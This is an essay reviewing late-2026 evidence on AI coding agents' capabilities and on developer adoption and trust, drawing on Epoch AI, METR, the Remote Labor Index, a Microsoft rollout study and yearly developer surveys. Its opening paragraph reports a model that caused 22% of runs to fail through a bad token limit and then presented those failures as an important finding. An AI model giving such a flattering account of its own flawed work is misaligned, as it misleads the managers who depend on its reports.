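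Some of the mistakes would be easy to miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The report would look complete to a manager who did not check the set-up. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style and asked for a chart to match, but it included so much information that the point was lost, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

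A score of 65% does not mean that models can do 65% of the work, because, as Hong and colleagues say, the requirements they meet may be the easy ones. A model can also have a high average and still rarely meet every requirement of a task. As with the 20-step job, a model that meets each of 20 requirements 90% of the time would meet all of them only 12% of the time. If real tasks are at all like this, the average could rise for a long time while every task still fails, and then many tasks could become possible in a short time.

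Making a basic chart has already reached that point. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so the researchers removed the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. The removal also affects how to read the headline, because if a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the remaining tasks however much they improve. With the chart task included, the leading model would usually have passed one task out of twelve.

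The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at designing experiments or interpreting results. The test had only 11 tasks, all from one institute, and some didn't involve programming, so it is better evidence of the judgement needed alongside coding than of coding ability.

Models show a similar weakness on METR's latest set of tasks. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

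Models have improved a good deal in ways these results don't show. Newsroom America reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are rated "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design might meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a time horizon for evaluation design would require experts to read many designs and apply the same standard from year to year.

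### Freelance projects

The largest improvement on realistic work is on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often people judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

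On November 8, 2026, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cited the index as starker evidence than Epoch AI's 65%, writing that the best agent had automated only 2.5% of 240 projects in 23 fields. That result came from models already a year old, while the article was about Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published the newer figure, 41.3%, the next day.

According to the same comment, the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the early failures and incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%. An agent can catch many incomplete or malformed files by opening them and checking them against the client's brief, much as Toumbourou's agent caught problems in a game by playing it. Work that is complete but mediocre is harder for an agent to fix, because the agent first has to recognize that it is mediocre.

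The best model scores 41.3%, so it still fails on most projects, and the choice of model makes a large difference. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each score about 21%, though both were leading models only weeks earlier. A client who tried one of them in October would have seen it fail on about four projects in five. The index also covers much more than programming, so these scores don't measure coding ability.

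Models succeed at a fifth to two fifths of freelance projects but at none of Epoch AI's tasks. Luck could explain some of the difference, since a model that succeeds 21% of the time would fail 11 independent tasks in a row about 7% of the time. The kinds of work also differ. A freelance project usually comes with a brief and the necessary files, because the client was hiring a stranger. A new employee at Epoch AI has to work out unwritten standards from examples, which was one of the things the models did badly. Epoch AI had also removed a task that a model could do.

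### Where the early complaints stand

By late 2026 the complaints that users and researchers made in the first years had fared very differently.

| Early complaint | Standing in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI is useful only for boilerplate and short snippets | Overtaken | The best models succeed about half the time on well-specified software tasks that take a person a work week |
| Agents can complete almost no paid projects | Overtaken | Remote Labor Index: from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
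| AI slows down experienced developers | Weakened | From 19% more time to 18% less for returning developers, in a trial that probably understates the benefit |
| Models call functions that don't exist | Weakened | Agents compile and test the code before handing it over |
| Code that passes the tests may still be unacceptable | Persists | Maintainers would refuse about half of such fixes |
| Agents show poor judgement on open-ended work | Persists, but less severe | No result met Epoch AI's standard; METR found no AI-designed evaluation useful |
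| Users misjudge how much time AI saves them | Persists | Developers felt 20% faster and were 19% slower |

The findings described as "overtaken" are overtaken for people who use the strongest models in a good harness. Someone using a small model on a free plan may still run into the failures of 2025, and would be right to criticize that tool for them.

The slowdown is the hardest finding to judge. The first trial tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and its result applied only to experts working in code they knew well. The second trial does not establish a speed-up, so on a strict reading nothing has yet overturned the first. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and the best models of November 2026 had one of about 40 hours. It would be surprising if that made no difference to a two-hour task. How much it helps an expert is less clear, because METR measures task length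 by how long newcomers to the code take. It is therefore reasonable to stop quoting the 19% as a description of current tools, and to distrust any precise figure for how much time they save.

The evidence on invented functions is about how agents work and doesn't include a count of errors. Compilers also don't catch mistakes like the swapped read and write commands in Chisnall's code. As the obvious mistakes disappear, mistakes that compilers miss will make up a larger share of the rest, so a user who relaxes because the code always runs may be taking more risk than before.

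The evidence for the complaints that persist varies in age. Researchers tested judgement in October and November 2026, on models then at or near the frontier. The newest model whose code the maintainers reviewed was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before Opus 4.5, the model that changed many programmers' minds. Maintainers may well refuse a smaller share of code from the models of late 2026, particularly as code quality was already improving from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. But passing tests should remain an incomplete measure of whether maintainers would accept the code, because a test checks only what somebody thought to test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found tasks whose tests would let an incomplete fix pass, which suggests that harder benchmarks have the same problem. METR adds that maintainers could change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code.

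Better models won't directly fix people's estimates of how much time they save, because the error comes from guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. Large savings are easier to recognize, so a developer who finishes a 20-hour job in two hours is unlikely to be wrong that AI saved her time. But agents also make the comparison harder, because she may run several at once, take on jobs she would never have started by hand, and forget how long the work used to take. The Anthropic staff who reported in October 2026 that AI made them about 12 times faster were making the same kind of estimate as METR's 16 developers, with less recent experience of working without it.

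## Do early experiences predict later adoption?

Liking a tool, trying its successor, and continuing to use that successor don't always go together, though people often assume they do. The Thoughtworks developer, for example, gave up on Copilot's agent mode but still tried its terminal agent. An employee whose company switches tools may use the new one every day without liking it.

Company records show who tried a tool and who kept it, and questionnaires show who liked it. Hardly any research connects the two.

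### Who tried Microsoft's new agent, and who kept it

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two terminal agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies the rollout using usage records of tens of thousands of engineers from January 5 to April 29. Earlier studies of public code could detect AI use only where it left a visible trace, so developers who removed the trace looked like non-users. Microsoft's records also cover engineers who had access to the tools but never opened them.

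The part of the study about adoption deals only with Copilot CLI. The researchers left out engineers who had access to Claude Code, because they faced a different choice, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before January 5. They measured two outcomes:

- Initial use: the first week in which an engineer opened Copilot CLI.
- Retention: use on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with the first use, which is about half the working days in two weeks.

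This measure of retention separates people who dropped the tool within days from people who began using it regularly, but it doesn't measure use in later months. It counts an engineer who uses the agent daily for two weeks and then never again as retained, but not one who gives it a large job every Friday for a year. The researchers also tried thresholds of 3 and 7 days, but over the same 14-day period.

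The measure of earlier experience was the number of days on which each engineer had used Copilot in a code editor during the 13 weeks before the rollout. Engineers with 1 to 14 such days had 49% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week than engineers with none, and those with 60 or more had 83% higher odds. But among engineers who tried it, those who had used Copilot in the editor had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it.

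These percentages are changes in odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), not in probability. Suppose an engineer who never used Copilot in the editor has a 2% chance of trying the new agent each week, and a 40% chance of keeping it if she tries it. For a near-daily Copilot user, the chance of trying it rises to 3.6% a week, and the chance of keeping it falls to about 36%.

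| Invented example, over 16 weeks | Try the agent | Try it and keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers who had not used Copilot in the editor | 28 | 11 |
| 100 near-daily users of Copilot in the editor | 44 | 16 |

So users of the old tool can be more likely to become regular users of the new one, despite their lower retention. This would stop being true only if nearly everyone eventually tried the new tool.

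Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers who already trust AI in their editor are quick to try a new AI tool but have a familiar one to fall back on, while engineers without that fallback are more committed to the new tool if they keep it. This is plausible, but if habit were the main reason, the heaviest Copilot users should have been the least likely to stay with the new tool. Retention was lower by about the same amount for people who had used Copilot on at most 14 days in 13 weeks as for heavier users.

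Curiosity could produce the same pattern. In the invented example, 16 more people try the agent in the group of near-daily users. If these 16 are only mildly curious and 5 of them stay, the group's retention falls from 40% to 36%, even though the old tool did not affect anyone's willingness to stay.

The choice of sample may also have contributed. The study excludes engineers who had used Copilot CLI as a preview before January 5. These engineers were probably also keen users of AI in the editor and likely to keep the new agent, so excluding them would make editor users look less likely to keep it than they really were.

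### Past use is not past satisfaction

None of these figures shows whether engineers who liked the old Copilot were more likely to adopt the new one. A day counted as a day of use if an engineer accepted just one suggestion or sent one chat message, so an engineer who found Copilot invaluable and one who found it frustrating could have identical records.

The engineers with no days of use are just as mixed. Microsoft had offered Copilot in the editor for several years, so this group includes people who never tried it and people who tried it in 2023, disliked it and gave up. Their lower odds of trying Copilot CLI could mean that disappointed users rarely come back or that some engineers have no interest in AI tools, and 13 weeks of records can't separate these explanations.

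### The influence of colleagues

Colleagues' use of Copilot CLI better predicted whether an engineer would try it than the engineer's own history did. The researchers looked at whether colleagues in three groups had used the tool in the previous two weeks. For each group, they compared engineers who had users in it with engineers who had none.

| Colleagues who had used Copilot CLI | Odds of trying it | Odds of keeping it |
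|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same senior manager | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| At least a quarter of those with whom the engineer regularly exchanged code reviews | 54% higher | Higher by a similar amount |
| The engineer's direct manager | 82% higher | 22% higher |

A senior manager is the manager's manager. If an engineer has a 2% chance of trying the agent in a given week when no one under the same senior manager uses it, a 216% increase in the odds raises that chance to about 6%. Job grade and years at the company made much less difference. Engineers who merged more code before the rollout were somewhat more likely both to try the agent and to keep using it.

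If colleagues influence one another, their influence could matter most for people who gave up on an earlier tool. These people no longer learn about the tools by using them, but they can still watch a colleague finish a job with the current version.

However, Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't separate influence from the tendency of similar people to work together. Engineers under one senior manager often work on the same product in the same programming language. If an agent suits that code, many of them may take it up independently. A training session or an instruction from the senior manager would have the same effect. The researchers compared engineers in the same week and broad division, which removes the effect of a company-wide campaign but not of one department's.

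The figures give some reason to suspect shared circumstances. People who review each other's code see each other's work closely, yet use among them predicted adoption less strongly than use in the wider group, where many people may barely know one another. I would expect the opposite if watching colleagues were the main cause.

 But the two groups overlap, which makes their separate estimates hard to compare.

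Employers also make some of these choices for their engineers. Shortly after April 29, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers left out data from after the announcement because engineers who had to switch would have looked like voluntary adopters.

### Whether early gains last

A good first month may reflect novelty. To test this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5. They used data from engineers who never used the agents to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than estimated (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in October 2025, they found almost no effect, as expected.

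The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. The researchers conclude that it didn't fade, because a difference of this size could be noise. But if we treat the two estimates as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 10 points to a fall of 29, so the data are consistent with both a steady gain and the loss of most of it. The result also covers only people who started in the first week, who were probably the keenest. And the study counts pull requests, a weakness it shares with the earlier field studies.

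*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured commits and lines of code in open-source projects that adopted the editor Cursor. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the projects' early gain had weakened by the second month and disappeared by the third.

The Microsoft researchers think the contrast is real and offer two explanations. One is that agents from 2026 are better than the 2024 and 2025 versions of Cursor. That can't fully explain the contrast, because they also cite two studies of coding agents, including one of Claude Code, in which large early gains faded.

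Their other explanation is that the mix of users changed. The Cursor study measured whole projects, and less enthusiastic developers may have joined the early adopters over time. If one developer gains 30% and four later ones gain 5% each, the average falls from 30% to 10% even though nobody's gain has shrunk. The Microsoft estimate is based on a fixed group, so newcomers could not lower it.

Growing code complexity may also have slowed the Cursor projects down. He et al. link Cursor to greater complexity in the long term, and complex code takes longer to change. If agents have the same effect at Microsoft, four months may be too short to see it.

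A fading gain doesn't show that developers stopped using Cursor. They may have used it every day with no remaining benefit, and commit counts would look the same either way.

Popularity is also a poor guide to output. Public comparisons in early 2026 generally favored Claude Code for independent work. But Microsoft's engineers, compared with weeks when they used no agent, merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers suspect that engineers used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI worked better with Microsoft's systems. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI.

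### First impressions and later attachment

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) of the University of Auckland surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They could match the answers of 95 engineers across the two surveys. In the first, participants gave their initial impression of AI coding assistants. In the second, they said how disappointed they would be to lose the assistants.

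The two answers were modestly linked, with a rank correlation of 0.30. If both opinions follow a bell curve, an engineer in the more favorable half at the start has about a 60% chance of being in the more attached half six months later, compared with 50% if the two opinions were unrelated. With 95 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5.

The link may partly reflect memory. All participants were already using the tools in October 2024, so they were recalling their first impressions. Vella and Blincoe did not ask how long ago they had formed them. Someone who has come to depend on an assistant may remember liking it from the start. Some people also give favorable answers to most questions, which could contribute to the link.

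By the second survey six months later, 82% of participants used a different combination of tools, and the average number of tools per person had risen from 1.9 to 2.9. The correlation is therefore better evidence of attitudes to AI assistants in general than of loyalty to one product.

Opinions about the experience of coding were less stable than opinions about productivity. In both surveys, 84% said AI had made them more productive. But the share of matched participants who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. None of the roughly 13 people who began with such a complaint rated all three aspects positively six months later, though the group is small, and only 37% of those who began with positive ratings on all three still gave them. The engineers who began with a complaint kept using AI, so a bad experience doesn't always lead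 people to reject it.

The study can't show how often early experience predicts later adoption, because both surveys covered only current users. In the first, 15 people who didn't use AI assistants skipped to the end of the questionnaire. Anyone who gave up the tools before the second survey would also have skipped to the end, if they responded at all. Vella and Blincoe therefore describe their productivity result as "84% of continuing users", rather than 84% of everyone who tried the tools.

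Leaving out people who quit can hide a strong effect of first impressions. Suppose 100 engineers try an assistant, and 60 like it and 40 don't. If 10 of the 60 (17%) and 30 of the 40 (75%) later quit, first impressions strongly predict quitting. But a survey of current users reaches only 10 of the 40 who were disappointed, and these 10 probably stayed because the tool turned out to be useful to them. They may be as attached to it as the other users, in which case the survey would find no link between first impressions and attachment.

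*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a much smaller study, avoided the problem of memory by recording opinions before and after a first day of use. Four developers used an agent on tasks from their industry. Their average desire to use AI fell from 4.5 to 3.75, equivalent to three of them answering one point lower, but they did not reject the agent.

Part of the disappointment came from how the developers used the agent. They asked it to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and each time it regenerated large parts of the code, which used up the time its first answers had saved. A developer can unlearn that habit in a week, so the first day was a poor guide to what the same agent could do for them later.

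In *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Looi (2026) surveyed 147 developers in late 2025 and asked about their plans to use AI. Those who thought AI made them more productive at coding were only slightly more likely to plan to use it more, with a correlation of 0.23. How often they already used AI for testing, and how easily it fitted into their work, were better predictors of their plans. But the developers answered all the questions in one sitting, and nobody checked whether they did what they planned.

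### Use and trust in yearly surveys

The largest surveys seem to show that people adopt AI tools while liking them less. The programming site Stack Overflow surveys tens of thousands of developers each year, and its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Tech.co's *Survey* reports that the share with a favorable view fell over the same years from 77% to 72% and then 60%. Trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

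Each survey reached different people, and the new users may have been more skeptical than the old ones, so the fall in trust doesn't show that developers lost trust as they gained experience. Suppose that only users answered the question about trust. Of every 100 developers in 2024, 62 used AI, and 43% of those, or about 27, trusted it. A year later, 79 of every 100 used it. If none of the 17 newcomers trusted AI and nobody else changed their mind, 27 of the 79 users would trust it. That is 34%, a fall almost exactly as large as the one in the survey.

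At least some newcomers probably trusted AI, so some people probably did lose trust. The surveys can't show how many did, whether they had bad experiences, or whether they were the ones who used AI less afterwards.

The 2026 results don't continue the decline. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% had a favorable view of AI, and 87% had some trust in its output, which the site compares with 31% the year before. But the new answer options describe conditions for trust, and the most common choice, at 48%, was trusting AI when the output is easy to verify. A developer who checks every line could have chosen that answer in 2026 after saying in 2025 that she distrusted AI. Only 23% trust AI for many tasks, so whether trust rose or fell depends on which answers we count.

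Google's yearly DORA survey of software teams, which had nearly 5,000 respondents in 2025 (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*), is no clearer. TechTarget reports that AI use rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, while the share who trusted AI at least "somewhat" fell from 87.9% to 70%. But the share with little or no trust also fell, from 39.2% to 30%. The two trust figures for 2024 add up to 127%, so they must count some people twice, probably those who trusted AI "a little". If everyone outside the 39.2% trusted AI at least somewhat, the comparable figure for 2024 is about 61%, and trust rose.

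Changes in who answers make the Stack Overflow series even harder to interpret. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey through Stack Overflow. The 2026 survey also changed its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. AI is also changing who visits the site. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited less for simple questions. Developers who now ask an AI instead may be less likely to see the survey.

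That survey also found that 71% of daily users viewed AI favorably, compared with 62% of all respondents. People may use AI daily because they like it, come to like it through daily use, or stop using it because they don't like it. Researchers would have to survey the same people again to tell these explanations apart.

### The missing study

Each of these studies covers only part of the path from a first experience to later adoption.

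| Source | Opinion of the tools | Trying a later tool | Continued use | Same people over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Not linked to use | Yes | First two weeks | About seven months |
| Vella and Blincoe | Yes | Not linked to opinion | Current users only | Six months |
| Looi | Yes | No | Intention only | No |
| Stack Overflow | Yes | No | Current use | No |

No published study seems to follow people whose first trial went badly across several generations of models. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys of people who use AI for coding and found that most were short-term. They also found no analysis focused on agents.

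Some people who give up on a coding tool post about it in online forums. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) used a language model to sort 14,714 posts from Cursor's forum, and one of the labels was for trials that failed or ended. One user still couldn't log in weeks after downloading the program, a problem that a better model would not have fixed. Over two years, complaints shifted from access and setup towards pricing and reliability. But the study tracked posts rather than individual users, so it misses people who uninstalled the tool without posting about it.

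A study that fills the gap would need to start before people form an opinion and keep track of those who leave. It could work like this:

1. Recruit developers who have never used a coding agent, and ask them which of ten described jobs they think an agent could do.
2. Randomly give half of them a frontier model for their first two weeks and the other half a cheaper, weaker one. Record which jobs succeed and what the developers think of the tool.
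3. Give everyone access to the same current tools from then on, and let them choose whether to use them.
4. For two years, record who tries each major new release and who is still using it after two weeks, three months and a year. Include everyone who stopped.
5. At each release, offer a random half of the people who stopped a paid hour to test the new version on their own work. Then repeat the question about the ten jobs.

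Randomizing the first experience matters because people who have bad trials may do harder work or put in less effort, and either could also affect what they adopt later. The paid hour would show whether disappointed users stay away because they lack evidence or because the tool still doesn't suit them. If they lack evidence, many of those who take the hour should keep using the tool.

If 55% of people with a good start tried the next release within six months, compared with 40% of those with a bad start, the study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were only 5 points, it would need about 1,500 in each group, which a company of Microsoft's size could manage. Because colleagues influence one another, or at least resemble one another, researchers should assign whole teams to the better or weaker model, which would require more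 people.

A large company might get a partial answer sooner from records it already has. GitHub changed the models behind Copilot several times, so new employees who started a month before a major improvement first used a worse version than those who started a month after it. Few people choose a starting date because of a Copilot update, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If those who started earlier are still less likely to use agents years later, the worse first experience is the likely reason. The records would not include employees' opinions of the tool, and employees who had used Copilot in a previous job would make the comparison less reliable.
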